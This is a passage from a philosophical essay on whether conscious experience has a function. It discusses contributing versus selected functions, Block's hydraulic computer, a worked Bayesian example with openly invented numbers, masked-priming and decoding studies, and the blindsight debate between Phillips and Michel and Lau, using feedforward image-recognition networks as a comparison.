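But feathers do help a pigeon fly. Its wing feathers are light and springy, and their lopsided shape helps generate lift. Flight is therefore a contributing function of the pigeon's feathers, which means that they help the pigeon fly, even if other animals fly without them. Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, take a more exact definition from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A part *P* of a system *S* has the function of doing *C* if *P* can do *C* in *S*, and an adequate explanation of some capacity of *S* appeals to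 *P*'s ability to do *C*. Here the system is the pigeon, the capacity is flight, and the feathers' ability to generate lift is part of the explanation.

A selected function is an effect that explains why natural selection favoured a trait. Some dinosaurs had feathers before any dinosaur could fly under its own power, so flight cannot explain why feathers first appeared, although it explains much about the shape of a pigeon's wing feathers. An effect can also be a selected function without being a contributing function, or the reverse. The ancestors of ostriches flew, but an ostrich's wing feathers now help at most with display or with regulating its temperature. Conversely, when an animal first got a little lift from its feathers, they helped it stay in the air, although selection had not yet favoured them for that.

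If a network recognises objects without experience, then experience isn't necessary for object recognition. Experience could still help animals recognise objects, just as a pigeon may need its feathers to take off even though a helicopter doesn't.

Researchers often argue that something is not a function of consciousness because it can happen unconsciously. Shepherd and Bayne think this is a mistake, even when humans are the ones doing it unconsciously. One capacity can improve another without being necessary for it. For example, people can usually tell what someone is feeling without seeing the person's face, but seeing it sometimes makes the judgement faster and more precise. Conscious experience might likewise help with some pictures and not others. Experience could also be necessary for a task without being important to it. A car may need a working starter to reach 180 mph, but its speed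 is mostly explained by its engine and aerodynamics.

The inference from an artificial network is weaker still, because the network is a different kind of system. Shepherd and Bayne point out that the same petrol has different effects in different vehicles. Similarly, experience could play a role in human vision that it would not play in a system with a different design.

### Conscious inessentialism

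Feedforward recognisers lend some support to conscious inessentialism, the thesis that any intelligent activity we perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness. Flanagan and Polger (1995) define the thesis this way in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* and defend it using zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences.

The philosopher Todd Moody objected that a planet of zombies would be detectable, since creatures without experiences would never invent words such as "dream" and "see". Flanagan and Polger reply that zombies might notice their companions bumping into trees. They might start shouting a warning that makes a companion turn its light-sensitive cells towards the tree, and eventually use "seeing" to mean having one's cells pointed the right way. This is unlikely, but no law of logic or nature rules it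 out.

Conscious inessentialism holds that any intelligent activity people do consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. A feedforward recogniser, if it lacks experience, is an actual example for one such activity, object recognition. It resembles people far less than a zombie would, because it matches their performance on only one task and often makes different mistakes even there.

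Flanagan and Polger suspect that consciousness helps human beings learn and influences their behaviour. They quote Flanagan's earlier remark that consciousness may be inessential to highly intelligent life in general and still be essential to our particular type of it. Zombies illustrate how creatures like us might have worked without experience, but what experience does in us depends on how we actually work.

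Epiphenomenalism is a claim about how we actually work, namely that experience has no effects on behaviour or on the processing that produces it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) also distinguishes conscious inessentialism, which it describes as the claim that consciousness is unnecessary for most behaviours, from epiphenomenalism, which it describes as the claim that consciousness is a by-product without causal influence. Neither view implies the other. Feathers are inessential to flight in general, but they still have effects in pigeons. An engine's noise does nothing to turn the wheels, but it may be impossible to build that kind of engine without the noise. Similarly, if experience were an unavoidable by-product of some kinds of intelligent processing, epiphenomenalism could be true and conscious inessentialism false.

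### The hydraulic computer

*Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (Block 1980) contains the best-known counterexample to the inference from machines to people, an imagined computer that works by moving water through pipes and valves. An electrical computer could compute the same results without water, but the hydraulic one would stop if someone drained it, so its water clearly plays a part in the computation. Similarly, the spring matters in a mousetrap that has one, even though other mousetraps work without springs.

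Block contrasts the water with the colour of the wires in an ordinary computer. The wires may be red, but the computer would run just as well if they were green. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Weak claim:** there could be another system that works in the same way but lacks the feature.
- **Strong claim:** this system itself could lack the feature and still work in the same way.

Both claims are true of the colour, but only the weak one is true of the water. Anyone who says that experience makes no difference in people is making the strong claim about experience. The success of a feedforward network supports the weak claim at most, and not very well, since the network matches only a small part of what human vision does.

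Block was answering the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who had argued that no state could have all the causes and effects of pain without the feeling of pain. If one could, Shoemaker reasoned, the feeling would make no difference to anything and we could not know about it, but we do know what our pains feel like. Block accepts that we could not know about a feature with no effects, just as nobody could learn the colour of the wires in a computer that cannot be opened. But he denies that the weak claim implies that the feeling is without effects. *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* defended Shoemaker's original conclusion against Block. Neither side's position supports the inference from networks to epiphenomenalism. If Shoemaker is right, the weak claim is false of experience, and so is the strong claim, because it entails the weak one.

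Shoemaker's reasoning also contains an argument against epiphenomenalism. People talk about their experiences and seem to know about them, which is puzzling if the experiences have no effects. Flanagan and Polger's zombies weaken this argument somewhat, because they too would talk about "seeing", without experience causing it. But as with the hydraulic computer, the fact that something else could cause such talk in zombies does not show that experience doesn't cause it in us.

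Block's analogy shows that an inference is invalid, not that experience resembles the water. We know how water pressure moves a valve, but nobody has a comparable account of how experience might move anything. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) leaves the question open by sketching three possible designs for the mind. In one, adapted from the psychologist Daniel Schacter, experience is the gateway through which information from specialised systems, such as one for faces, reaches an executive system that controls reasoning and report. In another, experience and the executive system are the same thing. In the third, experience comes after the executive system and has no influence on action. A feedforward recogniser has nothing like this executive system, so its success is equally consistent with all three designs.

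### Experience and the brain states that are experiences

Suppose researchers found that some recurrent process in the visual cortex helps people recognise objects and is a visual experience. One could still ask whether it helps *because* it is an experience. A red wire helps a computer run, but not because it is red. Similarly, a brain state that is an experience also has a chemistry, a pattern of firing and connections to other states, and these might explain everything it does.

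This makes the function of experience as such very hard to test. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1998 that consciousness allows information about the state of the body to influence an animal's choices. Part of their evidence came from rodents that ate pellets and received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rodents developed an aversion to the pellets unless they also received ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. This suggests that they needed to feel sick in order to learn the aversion. But ondansetron blocks serotonin receptors, so it altered the animals' brain chemistry as well as anything they felt, and the experiment cannot show that the feeling itself made the difference. Any experiment that changes experience by changing the brain will have the same problem.

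It would be unfair, though, to demand that experience have an effect independent of all brain processes. A mammal's heart pumps blood by contracting rhythmically. The rhythm does nothing apart from the muscle, and other pumps, such as an Archimedes screw, move liquid continuously, but the rhythm is still part of how the heart pumps. The colour of a wire, by contrast, plays no part in how the wire carries current. Experience might be part of how the brain works, as the rhythm is part of how the heart works, or it might make no difference, like the colour of the wire.

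Which of these it resembles depends partly on what experience is. Block points out in the 1995 article that if experience is identical to some kind of information processing, it has whatever functions that processing has, but if it is only a by-product, it has none of them. Recurrent processing theory holds that visual experience *consists in* recurrent processing. This is most naturally read to mean that the two are identical, in which case if the recurrent processing helps with a task, so does the experience. But someone who thinks that recurrence merely produces experience can accept all of Lamme's recordings and still be an epiphenomenalist.

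### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The effect of the networks' success on different views about function is easier to see with numbers. The following numbers are invented, and only the way they change matters. Take recurrent processing theory for granted for the moment, and consider three hypotheses about recognising objects in ordinary photographs:

- **Necessary:** no system can do it without experience.
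- **Contributing:** experience helps people to do it, but other systems can do it without experience.
- **Idle:** experience does not help even people to do it.

"Helps" here means that the brain states that are experiences help, whether or not they do so because they are experiences.

Suppose someone in 2010 gives these hypotheses probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, then estimates how likely feedforward networks are to match people in tests under each one. If experience is necessary, the networks should fail, so this person allows only a 2% chance that misleading tests will make them appear to succeed. If experience contributes, the chance is perhaps 50%, since much depends on computers and training data. If experience is idle, the chance might be slightly higher, say 60%, because the human brain would already be managing the task without help from experience.

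Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the result, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, which is 0.006 + 0.200 + 0.180 = 0.386.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the networks' success | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 30% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Contributing | 40% | 50% | 51.8% |
| Idle | 30% | 60% | 46.6% |

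The networks' success almost eliminates the hypothesis that experience is necessary. The idle hypothesis rises from 30% to nearly 47%, mostly because it takes a share of the probability that the necessary hypothesis has lost. It would still rise to 42% if the chance of success were 50% on both of the surviving hypotheses. The ratio of the other surviving hypothesis to the idle one moves only from 4:3 to 10:9, so the networks' success is weak evidence for choosing the idle hypothesis over the other.

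Different numbers could make the shift larger, but they would need a justification. To make the idle hypothesis nine times as probable as the contributing one, the networks would have to be twelve times as likely to succeed if experience is idle in people as they would be if it contributes. It is hard to see why they would be, because whether engineers can solve a problem with filters and millions of labelled photographs depends very little on how the human brain solves it.

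The result also depends on how confident the person is in recurrent processing theory. Suppose they are only 60% confident and think that, if the theory is false, feedforward networks could have whatever experience recognition requires. The chance of success on the necessary hypothesis then becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% = 21.2%, and the hypothesis keeps a probability of about 14% because the person still has doubts about the theory.

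Even certainty that experience is idle in this task would not establish epiphenomenalism, since experience could still help with other tasks.

### Evidence that would separate the remaining hypotheses

One could test whether experience helps recognition in the same way as one would test whether feathers help a pigeon fly, by altering it and observing the effect. The experiment would leave a person's feedforward sweep intact, prevent the experience, and measure how well the person still recognises things. Suppose that accuracy falls, and that this result had an 80% chance if experience contributes or is necessary and a 20% chance if it is idle. Starting from the probabilities in the table, the probability of the contributing hypothesis would rise to about 80% and that of the idle one would fall to 18%. One such experiment would give much stronger evidence for choosing between these two hypotheses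 than the success of all the networks does.

The 20% allows for the possibility that the experiment disrupts something besides experience. In a note to the 1995 article, Block illustrates this danger with a story about Martians who want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for. They vaporise it, pipes burst noisily, everyone comes out to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices. Fitch and colleagues treat the harmful effects of disturbances of consciousness as preliminary evidence that consciousness has functions. This is some evidence, but two of their examples, schizophrenia and dementia, affect much of the brain, so there is a serious risk of repeating the Martians' mistake. Reasoning from blindsight carries the same risk, since Block argues that the loss of access can be mistaken for an effect of the loss of experience.

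More specific evidence would therefore be better. If experience contributes to recognition, small reductions in experience might cause small losses of accuracy, and the losses should be greatest on the kinds of picture that experience is supposed to help with. Timing also matters because an experience that begins after recognition is finished cannot have helped with it. Shepherd and Bayne recommend measuring how much each of several factors contributes to a capacity, instead of asking whether the capacity ever occurs without consciousness. Such evidence would not show that experience contributes because it is felt, but it could show whether the brain states that are experiences contribute at all.

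### Why evolution might not have used the unconscious route alone

A better argument that experience has no function combines feedforward networks with natural selection. The networks show that an unconscious route to recognition exists, and the brain has a feedforward sweep of its own. If this route is easier than one involving experience, selection should have favored it alone. Since people do have visual experience, that experience is probably not there to help with recognition. If a similar argument works for every other task, experience is probably a by-product.

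Flanagan and Polger raise this kind of challenge to several proposed benefits of consciousness. Even if the stream of consciousness gives a control centre in the brain only the information it needs, that would not explain why the information has to be conscious. Pain makes us avoid injury, but sensors connected directly to the right movements could do that too. Male luna moths fly miles to a mate by detecting chemicals in the air, and it is unclear what they would gain from experiencing a smell. Learning does not seem to require consciousness either, since computers learn. In 1995 Flanagan and Polger knew of no credible account of why consciousness evolved.

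Fitch and colleagues point out that natural selection cannot act on inner contents that have no outward effects, so it can favour experience only if experience affects what animals do. But having effects is not enough, because selection would favour an unconscious process that worked equally well and used fewer resources. *The function(s) of consciousness revisited* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether consciousness has effects from what advantage it gives over non-conscious processing. The argument from selection challenges the supposed advantage. Even if it succeeded, experience might still have effects, including useful ones.

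The argument assumes that the unconscious route was available to evolution and was at least as good as the conscious one. The evidence so far makes the second assumption doubtful for difficult pictures, because people who can take their time do much better than networks that work in a single pass. Even for easy pictures, evolution may not have been able to produce what engineers can build.

One reason is that brains and computers are made of different materials. An abstract for a keynote lecture at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), describes a recent dispute over whether consciousness depends on the computation a system performs or on what performs it. The lecturer argues that in living, conscious beings the two are inseparable. If so, a process that is unconscious in silicon might have no unconscious equivalent in nerve cells, and a brain could not use the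 unconscious version, however efficient it is. This is only a possibility, and if Lamme is right about the brain's feedforward sweep, nerve cells can do at least some of the work unconsciously.

Evolution also works by modifying what animals already have. Bats fly without feathers, but that does not make feathers useless to birds, whose ancestors had them before they could fly. Experience, too, may have arisen for one purpose and later served others. *The value of consciousness* (2025) proposes that it first conveyed roughly how good or bad different states and actions were for the animal, and later came to drive behaviour that works against evolutionary ends. If animals already had experience for a reason like this, using it in vision might have required fewer changes than perfecting a separate unconscious system. The existence of an efficient network today does not show which changes were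 easy for an animal hundreds of millions of years ago.

Finally, a brain has to do many jobs at once. A feedforward recogniser only has to choose from a list of categories, and its designers can give it as many labelled photographs as they can collect. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and learn from a few encounters, all with the same brain tissue and a limited supply of energy. The most efficient design for recognition alone need not be the most efficient design for all these jobs together. A process that seems superfluous for recognition might still be worth the tissue and energy it uses because it helps with other jobs.

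These replies weaken the argument from selection, but they do not show that experience was ever an advantage. Constraints could also have preserved experience even if it was useless. If every brain capable of the right processing unavoidably produces experience, selection could not have removed the experience without removing the processing. Comparing several lineages in which consciousness arose independently would help to choose between these histories. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) points out that theories on which consciousness arose only once, whether with all life or in a single human ancestor, leave only one case to study.

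## Masked images and blindsight: recognition without reported experience

Masking and blindsight come close to testing whether experience helps people recognise things. In both cases, people who report seeing nothing can still respond to some of what is in front of them. If they can recognise objects, then people can do this without experience, as the networks are supposed to. But if they manage much less, we can learn little about human vision from the networks' success.

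### Unseen numbers, faces and houses

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested whether people register the size of a number they do not see. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A number called the prime appeared briefly between two strings of random letters, which masked it. Participants then saw a clearly visible number, the target, and indicated as fast as they could whether it was larger or smaller than 5. They responded faster when the prime was on the same side of 5 as the target. For example, an unseen 9 sped up responses to a visible 6, but not to a visible 4.

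The participants' brains must have distinguished the primes, but they may not have registered their numerical size. Participants pressed the same key for every number above 5, and after enough trials the shape of a 9 alone might have triggered that key press. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that explains the effect by automatic links of this kind.

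It is also doubtful whether the *person* recognises the prime. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips and Block (2016) disagree about how much such effects prove. Phillips discusses an experiment in which people named the colour of a mask about 25 milliseconds faster when an undetectable prime had the same surface colour. The lighting changed between prime and mask, so the visual system must have corrected for it, a fairly sophisticated operation. But Phillips thinks the prime merely left the visual system better prepared to process the same colour again. Nothing suggests that the person could have used the prime's colour to make a choice.

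There are similar results for objects. In 2002, Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed each eye the same face or house in opposite colours, which made the picture invisible. Brain regions that respond selectively to faces or to houses still did so, as a face region did in Fahrenfort's experiment with textured faces.

### Decoding unseen pictures from brain activity

In *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, Mei, Santana and Soto (2022) looked across much of the brain for activity that indicated the category of unseen pictures. Mei and Soto (2025) describe the experiment and reanalyse its data in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*. Seven people each completed 1,728 trials in a brain scanner over six days. On each trial, one of 96 greyscale pictures appeared briefly between two bursts of visual noise.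 The participant judged whether it showed something animate, such as an animal, or inanimate, such as a vehicle, and then rated the experience as none, a brief glimpse or clear. A program continually adjusted how long the pictures lasted so that people would often report no experience. On average, the pictures lasted 25 milliseconds when people reported no experience and 47 milliseconds when they rated it as clear.

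When participants reported no experience of a picture, three of the seven still judged its category better than chance. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell from patterns of brain activity whether a picture was animate. It worked on unseen pictures, using activity along the ventral stream (the route through visual cortex associated with recognising objects) and in parietal and frontal areas. Classifiers trained on seen pictures also worked on unseen ones, so the brain seems to represent the two in overlapping ways.

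In the 2025 reanalysis, Mei and Soto trained classifiers on one person's brain activity and tested them on another's. Even with data from only the four people who had been guessing, the classifiers could identify the category from activity in visual and parietal areas, but not in prefrontal ones. The effects were small. Mei and Soto plot them on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 0.55, although some locations may exceed 0.55.

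Results from other experiments differ on how much can be decoded. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* reports that a classifier could distinguish animate from inanimate pictures when visibility was high (52% correct, where chance is 50%) but not when it was low (49.6%). *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* reports that unseen pictures could be decoded in only a few brain areas, including left high-level visual cortex. Mei and Soto suggest that their method was more sensitive because they ran many trials per person.

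Even if the brain represents the category, it may not be able to use it. Mei (2022), in *Assessing the representation of seen and unseen contents in human brains*, simulated this with feedforward networks that had learned to do the same task on noisy pictures. Sometimes a network failed to classify the pictures, but a separate classifier could still extract the category from its intermediate layers. This is a reasonable model of the four participants who were guessing, but it models failed recognition, whereas the feedforward recognisers in step 1 of the argument get the answer right.

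The scans measure slow changes in blood oxygen, so they also cannot show whether information about a picture's category reached parietal cortex during the feedforward sweep (in the first tenth of a second) or through later recurrent processing.

### Decisions based on an unseen word

Many early reports of unconscious influences on behaviour did not replicate, according to Yaron and colleagues, and in some experiments participants may have seen the prime on a few trials. But the failed replications could still hide a real effect. An unseen prime might speed up some people and slow down others, so the average effect could be close to zero even if the prime affected everyone. Yaron and colleagues applied three statistical tests that can detect such opposite effects to 26 null results from eight studies. The tests detected hidden effects in simulated data but found none in the real data. This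 makes it harder to attribute null results to opposite effects cancelling out, but it doesn't refute the experiments that did find an effect, because the researchers selected only null results.

Remiszewski and colleagues tested how complicated a decision can be if it depends on an unseen word. Forty Polish speakers each made 60 decisions, a third of them in each of three conditions:

- **Simple:** The participant reads that a sentence will describe Edward as either stupid or clever. The sentence appears word by word, with the last word masked, and the participant then decides whether to advise a friend to hire Edward.
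- **Medium:** The participant first reads that Mary wants to hire a physicist, or else an accountant. The masked word gives John's profession, and the question is whether Mary should hire John.
- **Complex:** Mary wants someone with a science degree, or else someone with experience of office work. The participant therefore also has to infer whether John's profession meets the requirement.

People were right 58% of the time in the simple condition, 54% in the medium one, and not reliably more often than chance in the complex one. Someone who knew the answer on 16% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 58%, and someone who knew it on 8% would score 54%.

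Remiszewski and colleagues suggest that consciousness may support the flexible use of information in reasoning. Their results fit this idea, but each extra step also makes a weak signal more likely to be lost, whether or not the step requires consciousness. Even the simple condition is very different from object recognition, because participants knew in advance which two words were possible.

### What GY and DB can do

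Patients with blindsight get much higher scores than this. The philosopher Ian Phillips reviews the evidence from the best-known patients in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. When GY was eight, a traffic accident destroyed his left V1, which handles the right half of the visual field, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. GY says that he lost all his vision to the right, and that as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. DB, whom the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied from the early 1970s, had a lesion in the right V1 and reported seeing nothing on the left. Metal clips in DB's brain have prevented researchers from mapping the lesion carefully. This matters because surviving islands of V1 could explain some of what a patient can do.

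Clinicians map a blind area by showing small lights at many positions and asking the patient to respond to the ones they see. To reveal blindsight, experimenters use a forced choice. They tell the patient that a stimulus will appear, then ask, for example, whether it was horizontal or vertical, or which of two intervals it came in. The patient has to pick an answer, even if it feels like a guess.

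With this method, DB could distinguish lines of different tilts and tell Xs from Os. GY could distinguish emotional expressions on faces and directions of motion, and in some conditions he judged direction almost perfectly. In a 1997 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a black disc flashed three times during one of two intervals, and GY had to say which. When he knew where in his blind field the disc would appear, he was right 98% of the time at one position and 97% at another.

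These are excellent scores on very narrow tasks. In the debate with Block, Phillips cites evidence that GY detects motion only as a change in brightness over space and time, without detecting an object that changes position. DB matched colours purely by wavelength and lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as having the same colour under different lights. Phillips also says patients with blindsight do not perceive form or objects. They could not name the contents of an ordinary photograph in the blind field.

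### Feedback with nowhere to go

Silvanto (2015), in *Why is “blindsight” blind?*, sets out and criticises recurrent processing theory's explanation of why these patients report no experience. Some signals from the eyes bypass V1 and reach later visual areas, which respond to things in the blind field. Disrupting these responses with magnetic pulses makes patients guess less well. In a healthy brain, the later areas also exchange signals with V1. According to the theory, there is no experience when V1 is gone because feedback from the later areas has no target, so this recurrent loop cannot form.

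Some patients report experiences in the blind field, which should be impossible if experience requires feedback to V1. Feedback to V1 also seems to take part in all visual processing, conscious or not, so its presence alone cannot make vision conscious. Finally, later visual areas receive much less input without V1, so patients may lack experience because the responses in these areas are too poor to produce it, rather than because feedback is missing.

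Silvanto proposes instead that awareness depends on synchronised activity across distant areas, which makes information available to many systems at once. Signals passing back and forth between V1 and later areas normally set the timing of this activity. Without V1, distant areas cannot synchronise, but a single area can still compare the firing rates of its own neurons, which is enough for a forced choice. On this account, human vision needs recurrence to become conscious, but the recurrence is not itself the experience.

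Blindsight is also hard to compare with artificial networks because losing V1 does not turn a brain into a feedforward network. Later visual areas still have two-way connections with one another. Lamme puts blindsight in stage 2 of his scheme, where features influence one another to some extent, rather than in stage 1 with the feedforward sweep. V1 is also the sweep's main entrance to the cortex, so losing it damages both feedforward and recurrent processing. The lack of experience is therefore only one possible reason why a patient does worse than a healthy person.

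### Is blindsight just cautious reporting?

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight consciously see the things they respond to, but that this vision is so poor, and so unlike ordinary sight, that they usually do not report it.

His argument uses signal detection theory, which assumes that the visual system always contains some evidence for a stimulus, and that the amount varies randomly even when there is no stimulus. D-prime (*d′*), the measure of sensitivity, is the average increase in this evidence when there is a stimulus, in units of the random variation. To say whether a stimulus was there, a person also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence above which they answer yes. Two people with the same *d′* can give very different answers if one of them has a stricter criterion.

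For example, suppose that *d′* is 1.5. The average evidence is then 0 without a stimulus and 1.5 with one, and a neutral criterion is halfway between, at 0.75. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey estimated in 1998 that GY's criterion in yes-or-no tasks was about 2 units above neutral, which in this example would put it at 2.75. The evidence from a real stimulus would exceed 2.75 only about 11% of the time, so GY would nearly always say no. In a forced choice between two intervals, however, he only has to pick the interval with more evidence. The probability that he picks the right one is

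$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.06) \approx 0.86$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *x* standard deviations above its average. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both intervals contribute random variation. So GY could say yes to 11% of the stimuli and still choose correctly 86% of the time, using the same evidence for both tasks. We would not need to suppose that he had a separate, unconscious kind of vision.

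There is good evidence that patients' reports depend on how experimenters ask. In 2001, Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed GY bright stimuli across his blind field and told him to press a button when he *saw* something. He rarely pressed it except near the centre of gaze. When they told him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same stimuli across large parts of the blind field. Weiskrantz found a similar difference in another patient, EY. In the flashing disc experiment, when GY scored 98% and 97%, he reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials and remarked that he was "seeing a lot".

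### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients have some awareness of certain stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast ones. They think the strongest cases of blindsight involve faint stimuli that are still or slow. They also argue that the awareness patients report is often of the wrong kind to explain their performance. The patient GY could not judge whether a line was horizontal or vertical from a vague sense that something happened. That sense might come from a side effect of the stimulus, such as an eye movement, which could explain why he says he is aware of things he does not claim to see.

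Their best evidence comes from a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. GY reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side, so he does not seem to have been more cautious there. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on that side.

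Phillips argues that equal accuracy does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell which traffic light is on by its position, and so perform as well as other drivers, while seeing something different. If GY's experiences on the blind side are strange enough, he might reasonably hesitate to call them seeing. Michel and Lau find this explanation ad hoc. Reports of awareness also change *within* the blind field when experimenters alter a stimulus's position, speed or contrast, without matching changes in accuracy. Michel and Lau ask why the experience should become less visual in just those cases.

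The dispute also concerns what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a standard for answering a question. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system has to reach before it produces any experience. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet we do not have faint experiences of elephants all day. If damage to V1 left GY's perceptual criterion too high, his denials would be accurate, even though they would look like caution in the data. Several illusions that change what people see also appear in the data as a change of criterion, which supports the idea. Phillips objects that his explanation is simpler because it needs only one kind of criterion.

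Phillips is probably right about some of the stimuli that GY detects best, since GY says he is aware of them. The gap between 43% and 3% is harder for Phillips to explain, because he has to assume that GY has an experience detailed enough to guide his choices but so unlike vision that he almost never reports it. That is possible, but there is little independent evidence for it.

### More detailed questions about awareness

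A yes-or-no question may force people to deny faint experiences. Many researchers therefore use a graded scale, typically with four answers: no experience, a weak experience, an almost clear one and a clear one. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, review studies in which blindsight seems to disappear when patients use such a scale, because those who choose correctly also report at least a weak experience. Studies of unconscious perception in healthy people have had similar results. Kim and Chong think researchers may have overestimated both phenomena, though they do not deny that either exists.

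Some of this evidence is questionable. Michel and Lau point out that in a 2016 study by Chiara Mazzi and colleagues, the patient performed at chance on four of five tasks but reported some awareness on more than half the trials. These reports evidently did not reflect the information needed for the tasks. Mei and colleagues' participants could have reported a brief glimpse, but three of the seven still did better than chance on trials where they reported no experience at all. Those three may still have had glimpses too faint to mention, since people need a criterion for choosing the second-lowest level of a scale over the lowest, however many levels it has.

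*Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that this problem is general, and that researchers will make little progress towards consensus until they agree on how sensitivity and bias are related to consciousness. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* adds that many procedures set too strict a standard for classifying perception as unconscious, so studies may miss some of it.

Block prefers evidence from healthy people, because brain damage makes a patient's responses hard to interpret. His favourite method is continuous flash suppression. One eye sees a bright pattern that changes ten times a second, which can hide a picture shown to the other eye for ten seconds or longer. People often insist there is no other picture. In a 2011 experiment by Liad Mudrik and colleagues, hidden scenes became visible sooner if they contained something odd, such as a watermelon in place of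 a basketball. Block takes this to mean that the visual system had already related the object to its surroundings. Phillips replies that odd scenes might be easier to notice as they begin to emerge.

### The thirsty patient

Suppose Phillips is wrong and patients have no experience of anything in the blind field. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked in 1986 that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there. The patient's brain has information about things in the blind field, but the patient does not use it unless asked to guess. Since consciousness and the spontaneous use of information are both missing, one might conclude that consciousness is what lets us use information in reasoning and action.

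Block argues that this confuses two kinds of consciousness, attributing the function of access consciousness to phenomenal consciousness. The patient has no experience of the glass, so phenomenal consciousness is missing. Access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and the rational control of action, is missing too. Its absence is enough to explain why the patient does not reach for the glass.

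To separate the two, Block imagines a patient with superblindsight, who learns to guess without prompting until knowledge of what is in his blind field pops into his mind, the way some people just know what time it is. If there is an X on his blind side, he knows it, can say so and can act on it. If he could know about a glass of water in this way, he would reach for it when thirsty. But he says knowing about the X is quite unlike seeing one on his good side, because he has no visual experience of it.

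Block's example of superblindsight is meant to show that we can conceive of access to visual information without visual experience. He does not claim that anyone has superblindsight. If such access is conceivable, the thirsty patient's failure to act is not enough to establish what experience does.

However, the absence of patients with superblindsight could be evidence that information normally reaches reasoning and action through experience. If it does, destroying the experience would destroy the access too. Block allows for this, and calls the original reasoning "substantially confused but also substantially right". But one injury could also remove both experience and access without either loss causing the other. The psychologist Martha Farah drew a different lesson from the fact that blindsight is always worse than normal sight. She argued that if a separate system produced experience,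 damage to it should sometimes leave performance intact. Block replies that this assumes that experience does no processing of its own, when it might contribute as the water does in the hydraulic computer.

The example of the thirsty patient is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Block himself notes that patients probably cannot perceive shapes in the blind field well enough to pick out a glass. Phillips adds that people do not reach for a glass unless they think one is there, so a patient who is cautious about saying "I see it" will be cautious about acting too. Most patients can also rely on the intact half of their visual field. But TN, who has damage on both sides of the brain, walked along a corridor unaided and avoided obstacles, which appears to be spontaneous behaviour.

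### Patients and networks compared

The table compares feedforward recognisers with people who report no experience of a stimulus.

| | Feedforward recogniser | Healthy person, masked stimulus | Patient with blindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Close to that of people on typical photographs | Often at chance; 58% in Remiszewski and colleagues' simple condition | Nearly perfect in some simple tasks |
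| **Range of answers** | Often 1,000 categories | Usually two | Usually two |
| **Prompting** | Gives an answer for every image | The experimenter asks for a choice | Usually needs a request to guess |
| **Use of the result** | Whatever the designers connect it to | Small effects on speed or accuracy | Correct guesses, with little spontaneous use |
| **Grounds for denying experience** | Recurrent processing theory | The person's report | The patient's report, and the contrast with the good side |

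The accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the patients and masked participants chose among far fewer answers than the networks did. A correct choice between two equally likely answers conveys one bit of information, while a correct choice among 1,000 conveys about ten. GY's 98% is therefore a much smaller achievement than a network's 89% on ImageNet.

A standard recogniser also always makes a forced choice, picking a category even for random noise. Its designers could set a minimum score below which it outputs "nothing there", which would give it something like a response criterion. But that output would describe the image rather than report an experience, so we could not use it to tell whether the network had any experience.

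Engineers could connect a feedforward network to a robot arm that reaches whenever the network's output is "glass". The robot would do what the thirsty patient does not, and if recurrent processing theory is right, the network's part in this would involve no experience. But a fixed link from one category to one movement is not access consciousness. A robot that could use the category in reasoning and in many kinds of action would be more like the imagined patient with superblindsight, though most of that ability would come from the rest of the system, which might well contain recurrence.

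The claim that blindsight patients lack visual experience is based on their reports, while the claim that networks lack experience is based on the theory. If Phillips is right about those reports, blindsight is no longer an example of accurate vision without experience. The claim about networks would survive, but the theory would lose some support, because Lamme has cited blindsight as substantial evidence for the role of feedback to V1.

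The human evidence makes step 3 of the argument somewhat more plausible. It suggests that a brain can extract simple features and perhaps coarse categories without experience, and can sometimes use them to make a choice. This makes it less surprising that a machine might categorise photographs without experience. But nobody has recognised objects as well as people normally do while reporting no experience of them, so at that level the argument still depends on the networks and the theory.

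The parallel gives even less support to step 4, the claim that recognising objects is not what experience is for. People are usually less accurate when they report no experience, but this is weak evidence about whether experience contributes to recognition. One would expect lower accuracy even if experience did not help, because masked images are brief and damage to V1 cuts off most of the input to later visual areas.

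## The dorsal stream: guiding action without visual experience

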